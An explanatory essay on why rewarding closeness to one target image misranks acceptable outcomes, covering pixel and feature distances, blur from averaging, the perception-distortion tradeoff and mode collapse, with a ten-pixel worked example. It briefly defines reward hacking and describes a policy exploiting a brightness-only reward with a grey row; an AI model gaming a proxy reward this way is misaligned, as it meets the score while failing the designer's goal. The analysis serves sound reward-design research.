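# Why distance to a target image is a poor reward when many outcomes satisfy the goal

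## What it means to reward closeness to one example

A distance reward is a training score that rises as a system's output becomes more like one chosen example. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-reward outputs more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose outputs or actions, usually a neural network. Standard methods search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total reward.

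The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a designer often starts with only a description of the goal and has to convert it into something a computer can calculate. The result is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. Training can raise this score without achieving the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the way a reward compresses human objectives, which have a great many dimensions. The compression is drastic when a single photograph represents the goal "a cup on the tray".

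For the cup, the most direct reward would be a yes-or-no check that pays 1 if the cup stands on the tray and 0 if it does not. Something has to do the checking, though, and until the system first succeeds, every attempt earns the same 0. Yu and colleagues call this kind of reward extremely sparse and inefficient for training. The common way round it is to take a picture of a cup on a tray and pay for closeness to the picture:

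r(x) = −d(x, g)

Here x is the system's output, g is the reference (the single target image or example), and d is some distance between the two. The simplest choice is pixel distance, which adds up the squared or absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Euclidean distance takes the square root of the squared total, which changes the numbers but not how outputs rank against one reference. A feature distance uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. In the plain version, the reward is fixed, meaning that its formula stays the same throughout training.

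Rewarding closeness to one example has several advantages. Nobody has to label thousands of outputs as good or bad, and calculating the distance takes very little computation. Every output gets a score, even a very poor one, so a near miss can earn more than a wild one. A picture is also a very general way to state a goal. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained robots to reach whatever situation a goal image showed, without a hand-written reward for each task. They used a distance between image features because they judged raw pixels a poor measure.

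None of this causes trouble if the reference is the only acceptable outcome, but often there are others. Let the acceptable set A be all the outcomes the designer would count as meeting the goal. The reference g is one member of A, and the other members are valid variants. In robotics, *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a similar set. Its success states for a goal are all the states within a small tolerance of that goal when only a few coordinates are compared. In its example of a car in a maze, the goal specifies the car's position but not its heading, so the car can face any direction and still succeed. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same thresholded reward, 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside, as the sparse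 alternative to plain distance.

A tolerance around the reference is still a poor substitute for A. A cup at the far end of the tray may differ from the reference photograph in more pixels than a cup just off the tray. The photograph can also be ambiguous. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing robots that tidy rooms, notes that an object outside the camera's view could have several valid places. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) distinguishes goals that are particular states, such as exact block positions, from goals that are constraints many states satisfy, and treats reaching them as different problems. A distance reward turns the second kind of goal into the first by replacing the constraint with one state.

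### One white pixel, anywhere

In a toy case, an image is a row of ten pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The goal is exactly one white pixel, anywhere, with the rest black, so A, the set of images that meet the goal, has ten members. The designer picks the one with pixel 3 white as the reference and scores outputs by their squared pixel distance from it.

| Output | Images of this kind | Meets the goal? | Squared distance | Reward |
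|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 3 white (exact copy) | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 1 | No | 1 | −1 |
| Pixel 3 and one other white | 9 | No | 1 | −1 |
| One white pixel, not pixel 3 | 9 | Yes | 2 | −2 |
| Pixel 3 and two others white | 36 | No | 2 | −2 |

The blank image differs from the reference in one pixel, while each of the other nine valid images differs in two, because pixel 3 is black instead of white and some other pixel is white instead of black. The reward therefore ranks the blank image, which is a failure, above nine of the ten successes. All ten black-and-white images that differ from the reference in exactly one pixel are failures, and the nine valid variants tie with 36 images that have three white pixels.

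Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that when a forecast predicts a storm correctly but in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for missing the storm where it was and once for predicting it where it wasn't. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates the penalty for shifting a wave-shaped feature of height A (a number here, not the acceptable set) sideways by Δθ as A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], where ℓ is larger for finer detail. For small shifts the penalty grows with the square of ℓ, so it is largest for fine detail, and when the position is uncertain enough, leaving the feature out gives a lower expected error than including it. Some penalty for a misplaced storm is reasonable because people care where storms are, but position is irrelevant in the ten-pixel task, so both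 penalties are mistakes there.

The exact copy gets the highest reward and is in A, so a system that could always find the best-scoring output would meet the goal every time. The odd ranking of the other outputs matters only when something prevents the system from producing the copy. Suppose pixel 3 is broken and stays black whatever the system does. The highest reward still available is −1, and the blank image earns it, although the system could still produce any of nine solutions. A robot arm that cannot reach the exact spot in the photograph may have the same problem.

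### Four failures that look alike

Complaints about distance rewards often conflate four problems with different causes. One, shown in the table, is that valid variants score badly, sometimes below outputs that miss the goal altogether. This problem requires only a single reference and other acceptable outcomes, and it affects people who use the distance to compare finished systems as well as those who train on it.

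Rewarding closeness to a reference favors an average of the acceptable images only under further conditions. Suppose that on each attempt the designer draws one of the ten acceptable images at random as the reference and does not show it to the system. The policy cannot copy the hidden reference, so it does best by producing the average of the ten images, a row of ten dim grey pixels. Under squared distance, this row is closer to the reference on average than any acceptable image is, even though it lies outside A. This is the familiar explanation of blurry output from image networks. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), which studies networks that turn one kind of picture into another, states that Euclidean distance "is minimized by averaging all plausible outputs".

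If the policy can't see the reference, rewarding closeness to it can push the policy toward an average of the possible references. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, built an agent called SPIRAL that makes pictures by sending commands to a drawing program, and they trained it in two ways. In one, the agent has no target and must produce images that could pass for members of a collection, such as handwritten digits. In the other, the agent receives a target image and must reproduce it. Because it sees the target, its best answer is that target, and it gains nothing by averaging. The robots of Nair and colleagues also receive an encoded version of the goal image. A reference that never changes doesn't cause averaging either, even if the policy never sees it, because the policy can find it by trial and error.

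A prompt related to the reference does not necessarily give a policy enough information to match it. Suppose a policy receives the words "a drawing of a seven", and its output is compared with a different person's seven each time. The words don't specify the slant or whether there is a crossbar, but the distance penalizes the policy for differing from the reference in either.

Mode collapse is close to the opposite of averaging. The outputs are clean and acceptable, but they are always the same one or few. Suppose the designer of the ten-pixel task replaces the distance reward with a reward of 1 for any image in A and 0 for everything else. A policy that always lights pixel 7 then gets the same maximum reward as a policy that uses all ten positions equally. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this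 holds generally. With a single reward function, some policy that always gives the same answer is among the best, so maximising average reward cannot guarantee variety. Under the distance reward with pixel 3 as its reference, the best policy must always give the same answer, because a copy of the reference is the only best output. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. One cup on one tray needs no variety, but a tool that draws sevens for a typeface designer probably does.

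The last failure is that a reward can have its maximum in the right place and still be hard to learn from. Ganin and colleagues show in an appendix that, when the agent has a specific target, Euclidean distance is an optimal solution to the problem their learned image-scoring model is trained to solve. But they warn that this distance gives the same score to all images equally far from the target, even when some are closer in meaning, which can slow learning considerably. In the ten-pixel task, all nine valid variants are equidistant from the reference. If the white pixel moves step by step from position 10 to position 4, close to its position in the reference, the reward stays at −2 throughout.

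How much of a problem this is depends on what moves the system can make. If it can switch single pixels on and off, the distance is a decent guide, because erasing the stray pixel brings the reward to −1 and lighting pixel 3 brings it to 0. If it can only slide objects, as an arm does with a cup, the reward is flat until the last step. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) includes a similar measurement from a simulated task in which a point has to move to a goal position. Along one successful run, the pixel distance to the goal image stayed at the same noisy level until the point was near its goal. It didn't fall to zero even after the point arrived, because no two camera frames matched exactly.

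Outputs of middling quality can also hold training up. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, a common family that shifts probability towards outputs with above-average reward. They proved that, for a simple class of policies, an output with a mediocre reward can attract probability and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time if the policy starts out more likely to produce it than the best output. A blank row fits this description fairly well, since doing nothing is easy and gets a higher reward than most scribbles.

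### Where the fault might lie

We can use the evidence to ask when each of these failures occurs and which part of the setup causes it: the measure, the single reference, the fixed formula, or the maximisation of expected return. In the ten-pixel task, we can change these parts one at a time.

Changing the distance measure can fix the ranking failure while keeping the single reference image. Nair and colleagues object to pixel distance because similar situations in the world can look extremely different as images, and *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) likewise finds little correspondence between rewards computed from camera images and distances between the underlying states of the world. If the reference still has pixel 3 white but the reward compares only the total brightness of the two rows, all ten acceptable images score a perfect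 0 and the blank image scores lower.

Scoring each output by its pixel distance to the nearest of the ten acceptable images, instead of to a single reference, also fixes the ranking. The ranking failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the measure or the single reference is at fault, and in practice the choice of fix may depend on what the designer knows. The brightness fix requires knowing which feature matters. The nearest-image fix requires either a complete list of the images in A, which nobody has for acceptable sevens, or a rule that tests whether an image belongs to A, like the explicit conditions that *Rearrangement* offers as another way to state a goal.

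The brightness measure gives a perfect score to a row with every pixel at 0.1, because the row has the same total brightness as one white pixel on black. A policy that finds this exploit can keep using it, because the formula never changes. The alternative is to use the score of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the system's outputs from real examples, as the reward. If the policy keeps producing grey rows, the discriminator can learn to give them low scores. SPIRAL uses a discriminator in this way.

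With either repair, training still maximises expected return. Even when all ten acceptable images earn the same top reward, a policy that always lights pixel 7 gains nothing by changing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to this objective. They argue that training favours whichever outcome is already slightly more likely, even when the rewards are equal, and that better exploration only delays the collapse. If they are right, no improvement to the distance measure will produce variety on its own.

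Experiments rarely change one part at a time. In the task with a visible target, Ganin and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with a discriminator, which changed both the measure and whether it stayed fixed during training. There was still a single reference, and the agent still maximised expected return. If such a swap improves the result, the two unchanged parts can't be solely responsible for the earlier, worse result, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes made the difference.

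## Theory: which output a distance reward prefers

A calculation can change one part of the setup at a time, as experiments rarely do. Return to the ten-pixel task in which the designer draws a hidden reference on each attempt, with equal odds for all ten images, and call that reference G. Over many attempts, the score of an output x depends on its average distance to all the references the designer might draw:

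L(x) = E[d(x, G)]

E is the average over draws of G, and L(x) is the expected loss. The reward is minus the distance, so the output with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected reward. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls this output by its statistical name, the Bayes rule, and shows that it depends on which distance is used.

### The mean, the median and the most common image

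For squared distance, let m be the pixel-by-pixel average of the possible references. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

E‖x − G‖² = ‖x − m‖² + E‖G − m‖²

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of squared pixel values. The second part is the spread of the references around their mean m, which the system cannot change. The first part is zero when x equals m and positive otherwise, so m is the unique best output. This is true whether or not m is an acceptable image.

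In the ten-pixel task, each pixel is white in one reference out of ten, so m is a grey image with every pixel at 0.1. It differs from any reference by 0.9 at the white pixel and by 0.1 at each of the nine black pixels, so its squared distance is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The blank image always differs from the reference in exactly one pixel, so its squared distance is 1.0. A valid image matches the reference one time in ten and otherwise differs from it in two pixels, so its average squared distance is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice that of m.

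Absolute distance adds up separate pixel errors, so each pixel has its own best value. Making a pixel slightly brighter reduces the error for every reference that is brighter there and increases it equally for every reference that is darker. This lowers the total error only while the brighter references are in the majority, so the best value is the median. Every pixel is black in nine references out of ten, so the best output is the blank, with an average distance of 1.0. The smear's average distance is now 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, the same as a valid image's.

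A third option gives a loss of 0 for an exact copy of the reference and 1 for anything else. The expected loss is then 1 minus the probability of a match, and the best output is the most common reference, or mode. The ten valid images tie because each has an expected loss of 0.9.

| Output | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel at 0.1 | **0.9** | 1.8 | 1.0 |
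| Blank | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.0 |
| Any valid image | 1.8 | 1.8 | **0.9** |

Exact match is the only one of the three that ranks valid images first, but it is even sparser than a yes-or-no check on the goal, because a valid image gets no reward on the nine attempts in ten when the designer has drawn a different one. It also has to apply to the whole image. If the reward counts mismatched pixels instead, the blank image scores best again, because black is the most common value at every position.

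The blank's win has a close parallel in forecasting. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset over 100,000 days and compared three forecasters. The first knows how the values arise and always forecasts the true mean. The other two ignore the data. One always forecasts 5, and the other, the pessimist, always forecasts 0.05. The informed forecaster has a lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because rare large values pull the mean above the outcome on most days. A fourth forecaster, who knows in advance that absolute error will be used and so forecasts the median, has a lower absolute error than both, at 0.86.

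The ten-pixel result depends on the designer being equally likely to draw each valid image. Suppose instead that the designer draws the image with pixel k white with probability p. Outputting that image gives an expected distance of 2(1 − p) under either measure, while the blank still gives 1, so the valid image does better than the blank only if p is above one half. In that case it is the best output under absolute distance. Under squared distance, the mean is better than the valid image until p reaches 1, because even a rare alternative adds a faint grey pixel to the average.

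Absolute distance can do well when acceptable outcomes mostly overlap, and badly when they are small or far apart. Suppose the single white pixel is replaced with a solid white bar eight pixels wide, which can start at position 1, 2 or 3 with equal odds. Pixels 2 to 9 are white in at least two of the three references, and pixels 1 and 10 in only one. The per-pixel median is therefore a bar from 2 to 9, which is a valid image. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) says that averaging affects absolute error less than squared error. With exactly two equally likely values, though, every value between them is a median, so a blend has the same expected absolute error as either value.

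A system may also be unable to produce the mean. If it can only make black or white pixels, the best choice under squared distance is the available row nearest to m, which is the blank. If it must also light exactly one pixel, only valid images remain, and they all tie at 1.8. A drawing tool's physical limits may therefore prevent a blurred average even though the reward favours one.

These results also apply to a neural network that takes an input, because the network can in principle solve a separate problem of this kind for each input. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) make this argument about enlarging photographs in *Noise2Noise*. Many sharp photographs with edges in slightly different places shrink to the same small one, so a network trained on squared error learns to output their average. *Revisiting L1 Loss in Super-Resolution* (2022) adds that absolute error recovers the median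 instead, and that neither is necessarily a good estimate of any particular sharp image.

Lehtinen and colleagues also tested the three statistics by training networks to repair pictures using only damaged pictures as targets, and the results largely matched the theory. When random text covered part of each picture, squared error shifted colours towards the average colour of the text. Absolute error gave the right result, because most targets still had the original colour at any given pixel. When random colours replaced some of the pixels, absolute error worked until about half were replaced, after which the results drifted towards grey. Training with a loss that approximates the most common value at each pixel produced little drift even when 90% of the pixels were replaced.

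### Choosing at random

A policy can randomise, and a designer might hope that one which spreads its choices over all ten valid images would do better against a hidden reference. If the policy produces output x with probability π(x), its expected loss is

Σ π(x) L(x)

A random policy's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses of its individual outputs, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. For example, lighting a random pixel matches the reference one time in ten, and so does lighting pixel 7 every time, so both have an expected loss of 1.8. The argument requires only that the policy's random choice carries no information about G beyond what is in its input, which is true of any hidden reference.

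Squared distance actually makes variety expensive. For a random output X̂ that is independent of G, the expected loss is

‖E[X̂] − m‖² + E‖X̂ − E[X̂]‖² + E‖G − m‖²

The middle term is the spread of the policy's own outputs. For a policy that uses the ten valid images equally, the three terms are 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The policy could remove the middle term by always producing its average output, which is the smear. Under exact match, every way of choosing among the ten valid images has a penalty of 0.9, so variety neither helps nor hurts.

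### Can a better distance escape?

Blau and Michaeli ask in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) whether any distance avoids these problems. They study image restoration, where noise or blur turns an original image X into a damaged image Y, and an algorithm produces a restoration X̂ from Y alone. The original corresponds to the hidden reference, and the damaged image is everything the system knows about it.

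"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" evaluates a restoration algorithm by two numbers. Distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where X is the original, X̂ is the restoration, and Δ can be any measure that is never negative and equals zero when the two match. The perceptual index measures the gap between the distribution of originals and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, even if each output is nothing like its own original.

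Their smallest example replaces images with single numbers. X is −1, 0 or 1, with equal odds for −1 and 1, and the algorithm receives X plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Suppose X is 0 a fifth of the time and the algorithm receives 0.5. The mean of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities given that input, is about 0.34, which X can never be. Choosing the most probable value instead always gives a value X can take, but it gives 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one, so it misses the fifth of cases where X is 0.

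Blau and Michaeli repeated this with handwritten digits. They built a dataset from 54,000 digit images and 5,400 blank ones, put 100 random draws into a grid, added noise, and restored the grid both ways. The average produced blurred digits. The most probable image was blank more often as the noise grew.

The model produces so many blanks because one image in 11 is blank, while any particular digit image has a probability of 1 in 59,400. The blank therefore starts out 5,400 times as probable, and the noisy picture has to provide enough evidence to overcome that advantage. If black is 0 and white is 1, a digit with k white pixels provides k/(2σ²) units of evidence on average, where σ is the noise level, and it needs ln 5,400, or about 8.6. That takes about 17 white pixels at σ = 1 and about 430 at σ = 5, which is more than half of the 784 pixels in a digit image. Each blank output is acceptable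 on its own because it belongs to the dataset, but far too many of the outputs are blank.

A distance can happen to work in one setting. If X is never 0 in the number example, choosing the most probable value gives −1 and 1 equally often, just as X does. But by Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 1, an arbitrarily small change to the joint distribution of originals and damaged images can make the best algorithm's outputs stop matching the distribution of the originals. The theorem assumes that some damaged images have more than one possible original, and that only one algorithm minimises the average distortion.

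For each input, the best response depends on which originals are plausible given that input, not on how often the input occurs. The mix of inputs can therefore change while the best algorithm stays the same. Its outputs will match the originals under every mix only if, for each input, it draws from the plausible originals with exactly their probabilities given that input. But by the point about random choices, spreading outputs over many images can be optimal only if all those images tie for the lowest expected distance. Other ways of choosing among them would then be equally good, which contradicts the condition that there is only one best algorithm.

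Theorem 2 shows that if several algorithms tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong distribution of outputs. The definitions behind both theorems require a continuous range of images, so the theorems don't cover a list of ten images, but direct calculation gives the same result in the ten-pixel task.

Theorem 3 describes the tradeoff. Let P(D) be the smallest perceptual index that any algorithm can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D. This curve never rises as D grows, because a looser limit still allows all the earlier algorithms. If the measure of the gap between distributions is convex in its second argument, as most common ones are, the curve is also convex. A convex curve that starts above zero and eventually reaches zero must keep falling until it gets there, and it falls fastest at the start. So unless the lowest-distortion algorithm already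 matches the originals, improving the best achievable match always requires allowing more distortion, and each reduction in distortion sacrifices the most realism when distortion is already near its minimum.

Theorem 3 needs no condition on Δ, so it also covers feature distances, which compare images through a neural network ψ:

Δ(X, X̂) = ‖ψ(X) − ψ(X̂)‖²

The earlier calculation for squared distance also applies to features, so the best output is the one whose features are nearest to the average features of the plausible references. That output may not look blurred, but it may have features that no acceptable image has. Feature networks also discard information, so several images can have the same features and tie, in which case Theorem 2 applies. For example, if the only feature is total brightness, which is very crude, the smear gets the same perfect score as the ten valid images. A policy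 that always outputs the smear then scores as well as one that outputs all ten equally often.

Better features can still reduce the damage. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. They scored the results on six measures of distortion, one of them a feature distance, and on realism, using an automatic score that had agreed well with human ratings in an earlier competition. Whichever distortion measure they used, no algorithm had both the lowest distortion and the best realism, but the tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

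Feature distances also have limits in video prediction, where the position of a moving object is often uncertain. In *Comparing Correspondences*, Geng, Hamilton and Owens (2021) observe that networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore only small shifts. Once an object is more than a few pixels out of place, distances based on those networks lead to the same blur as pixel distances.

### What it costs to match the originals

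Blau and Michaeli also show that matching the distribution of the originals exactly requires at most twice the minimum average squared error. An algorithm can achieve this match by drawing its output at random from the plausible originals for each input, which statisticians call posterior sampling. Its average squared error is exactly twice the minimum because the output and the original are independent draws from the same distribution, and each contributes its own spread around the mean. In the ten-pixel task, the smear has the minimum error of 0.9, and drawing a random valid image has an average error of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) gives the same factor of two for image compression, where a decoder has to rebuild a picture from limited data.

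Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, later found the whole curve for squared distance. It has a simple form:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D(P) is the lowest average squared error for an algorithm whose outputs lie within a gap P of the originals. D* is the lowest average squared error with no limit on the gap, and outputting the mean of the plausible originals achieves it. P* is the gap between those means and the originals. The max sets the extra error to zero when P is above P*, because the means already satisfy that limit.

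The formula holds for one measure of the gap, the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the square root of the average squared distance between paired outputs and originals, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible. An output can be paired with any original, not only the one the algorithm was meant to restore.

The system in the ten-pixel task has no information about G, so its mean is always the same smear. The average squared distance from that smear to the ten valid images is 0.9, so D* is 0.9 and P* is √0.9, or about 0.95. If a perfect match is required, P is 0 and the formula gives D(0) = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which agrees with the earlier count.

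A designer who chooses a point between the two ends may still get no valid outputs. Freirich and colleagues prove that blending the lowest-error output with the best perfectly matching one, in the right proportions, is optimal at every point on the curve. Halfway along, the gap has halved, and the ten-pixel formula gives an error of 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125. The corresponding output always has one pixel at 0.55 and nine at 0.05, so it is never valid.

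Doubling the error is the worst case. Freirich and colleagues show that it is necessary when the input fully reveals some aspects of the original and gives no information about the others, and they think few practical tasks are like that. Suppose a number is drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and noise of the same variance is added. The mean of the plausible values gives an error of 0.5, and posterior sampling gives 1.0. Dividing the noisy number by √2 gives outputs with exactly the right distribution and an error of only about 0.59. This needs no added randomness because the inputs already vary enough. When the prompt is constant and many answers are acceptable, the input doesn't vary, so the system has to randomise for its outputs to match the whole set.

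Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, trained networks that each have an adjustable setting for moving along this tradeoff. In a test with two clusters of plausible answers, the lowest-error setting placed restorations between the clusters. Raising the setting moved them into both clusters but increased the squared error. They prove that adjusting the setting traces the best possible tradeoff curve exactly for bell-curve data with the same spread in every direction. Their experiments on photographs show similar behaviour, but they have no proof for that case.

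### A matching distribution is more than many tasks need

The perceptual index can be misleading for a task that needs no variety, like putting one cup on one tray. A policy that always lights pixel 7 is right every time, but its Wasserstein-2 gap from the ten references is √1.8, or about 1.34. That is larger than the gap of about 0.95 for the smear, which is never right.

Another common measure, total variation, reverses that order. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Pixel 7 scores 0.9 and the smear scores 1, the maximum. Blau and Michaeli relate this measure to how well an ideal observer can tell an algorithm's output from a real image when each is equally likely to appear. The observer would be right 95% of the time about the pixel-7 policy and always right about the smear. Neither policy matches the references, although the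 pixel-7 policy completes the task and the smear fails it.

So a distance can fail to preserve the distribution and still favour an acceptable output, and Geng and colleagues designed one that does. Their loss uses optical flow, which estimates how the contents of one image have moved in another, to match each pixel in the prediction to a pixel in the reference, and then compares the matched pixels. They shrink the estimated movements by 10% before the comparison so that misplaced objects still increase the loss.

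A simple test placed a car at random within a range around the centre of the picture, then searched for the image with the lowest expected loss. Absolute distance gave a blurred car, especially when the range was wide. With matching, the best image was a crisp car in the middle. The reference was still a single random draw and the formula was still fixed, so changing the measure was enough to remove the blur. The result still shows the car in only one place, which is fine for a designer who wants a plausible frame but doesn't help one who wants the full range of positions.

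Whether the average of acceptable outputs is itself acceptable depends on the shape of the acceptable set. *Constructive Approaches to Perception-Aware Lossy Source Coding* (2026) gives an example in which the originals lie on a circle. When a decoder gets only one bit of information about a point's position, the output with the lowest squared error is an average that lies strictly inside the circle. If the points are evenly spread and the bit identifies which half of the circle contains the point, this average is about 0.64 of the way from the centre to the edge. It falls outside the acceptable set because the set is curved. If the filled disc were acceptable, the average would be acceptable too.

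Averaging is also useful when the references are noisy versions of one right answer. The average of many readings from an unreliable thermometer is a good estimate of the temperature, provided the errors cancel out. Lehtinen and colleagues used this to train networks to remove noise from pictures without any clean targets. Across three test sets, a network trained on noisy targets scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, where higher is better, and one trained on clean targets scored 31.63. *Adversarial training for predictive tasks* (2020) recommends pixel distances when variation in the targets is noise that averages to zero, and advises against them when the variation comes from different structured outcomes.

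The theorems do not apply when the input determines the output. Blau and Michaeli exclude tasks in which each damaged image has only one possible original. In those tasks the mean, median and mode are the same image, so an algorithm that outputs it has zero distortion and matches the originals perfectly. The same holds for a drawing agent that sees its target, like SPIRAL in its second task, if the target is the only outcome the designer wants.

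The theorems also describe the best possible algorithm for a given distance. They don't predict whether training will find it, how long that will take, or what a partly trained system will produce.

### Distance to the nearest acceptable image

The calculations so far average the distance over possible references. A designer who knows the acceptable set A can instead reward closeness to whichever member is nearest to the output:

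r(x) = −min d(x, a), taken over all a in A

The rule still uses the squared pixel distance that favoured the smear earlier, but takes the minimum over the set instead of the average. All ten valid images now have a distance of 0, while the smear is 0.9 from every member of the set and the blank is 1. This removes both the penalty on valid variants and the advantage of averaging.

*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) studies this rule in a related problem, learning from incomplete labels, each a set of candidates that includes the right answer. It compares the distance to the nearest candidate, called the infimum loss, with the average distance to all the candidates, which is equivalent to drawing a reference from the set at random.

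One of their examples has three possible answers, a, b and c, of which c is right. Answer a is at distance 1 from both b and c, which are at distance 2 from each other. Five in eight labels list all three answers, and the rest are split equally between c alone, a with c, and b with c. The average rule chooses a, with an expected loss of about 0.73 against 0.81 for c, because a is within distance 1 of every answer. The nearest-candidate rule chooses c, which appears in every label, so its loss is zero.

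They also simulated measurements that give the size of a number but often lose its sign. A reading might show only that the number lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The average rule pulls the prediction towards the centre of that set, zero, which is in neither interval. The nearest-candidate rule produced a curve that passed through the permitted values. In classification tests, the nearest-candidate rule did better when the extra labels were concentrated on the most common class, but the two rules performed the same when the extra labels were spread evenly.

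Cabannes and colleagues assume that each set contains one right answer among wrong ones, and that the sets together are enough to identify it. In the ten-pixel task every member of the set is right, so there is no single right answer to identify. But both versions of the nearest-member rule need the set as an input, which is the main obstacle to using the rule as a reward.

An incomplete list can still lead the reward to rank a failure above a success. If the designer lists nine of the ten valid images, the missing one is at squared distance 2 from every listed image, while the blank is at squared distance 1, so the blank gets the higher reward. The missing image's reward doesn't improve until the designer lists that image itself. Drawings of sevens may not need such a complete list, since a new seven can closely resemble a listed one, but the number of examples needed depends on the distance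 measure. Pixel distance would need examples that cover small differences in position, slant and thickness, while a measure that ignored those differences could need fewer.

Even a complete list of the valid images doesn't ensure variety, because all ten earn the same maximum reward and a policy can keep repeating one of them without lowering its reward.

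## Theory and tests: why training settles on one valid outcome

When the reward is 1 for any valid outcome and 0 for anything else, a policy that always repeats one valid outcome has the same expected return as a policy that varies among valid outcomes. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls the expected return "completely flat" over all policies that never fail.

A flat objective favors neither keeping several outcomes nor dropping them. So if training regularly ends on one outcome, the cause must be how it approaches the maximum.

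### How a small lead grows

Sinha and colleagues analyse a stripped-down case in which the policy makes a single choice from a list of outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). Training moves the scores smoothly in whichever direction raises expected return fastest. The advantage a_i is the reward for outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. Raising z_i a little changes the expected return by p_i a_i per unit, so training changes z_i at that rate. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores, which gives Theorem 3.1:

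d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability because the policy learns about an outcome only by producing it, so common outcomes get more of the updates.

If two valid outcomes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a failure has probability 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 and both valid outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The log-ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 in favour of the more probable one, although their rewards are equal. If both had started at 0.4, the rate would be zero, but random sampling would soon make one more probable than the other.

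Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. Exponential growth requires the rate to stay above some positive level. When rewards are equal, every valid outcome has an advantage of f, the share of failures, so the rate is f(p_i − p_j). Training keeps reducing f, so the rate does not stay above any positive level.

When failures in the example have fallen from 20% to 1%, the leader has about 78% of the probability and the other valid outcome 21%, a ratio of about 3.8 to 1. The rate has dropped from 0.04 to below 0.006 by then; had it stayed constant, the ratio would be about 20 to 1. Cutting failures to 0.1% takes about nine times as much total training as reaching 1%, and brings the ratio to about 9.5 to 1. Late in training, f shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the ratio grows as a power of time rather than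 exponentially.

The idealised calculation still ends in collapse because f never quite reaches zero. If failures do disappear, though, the mixture of valid outcomes stops changing. Real training can reach that point early. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out that the methods they used learn from a group of outputs only when it contains both successes and failures. They agree that the updates produce concentration, even though equal rewards don't favour it. They also explain that concentration is hard to undo because, as a valid outcome becomes rare, its chance of appearing and its expected effect on the next update both approach zero.

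With unequal rewards, a worse outcome can become more likely relative to a better one. Suppose a common outcome has probability 0.5 and reward 0.9, a rare one has probability 0.1 and reward 1, and the rest are failures. The average reward is 0.55, and the log-ratio of the common outcome's probability to the rare one's rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.13. In the idealised case, the better outcome recovers once the average reward rises above 0.9. The worse outcome's early gain doesn't fit the abstract of Sinha and colleagues' own paper, which states that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward.

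### What a KL penalty preserves

Language models usually begin reinforcement learning already able to produce a range of outputs, and designers often add a KL penalty to keep them near that starting point. The quantity to maximise becomes the expected return minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs y. Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known formula:

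π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

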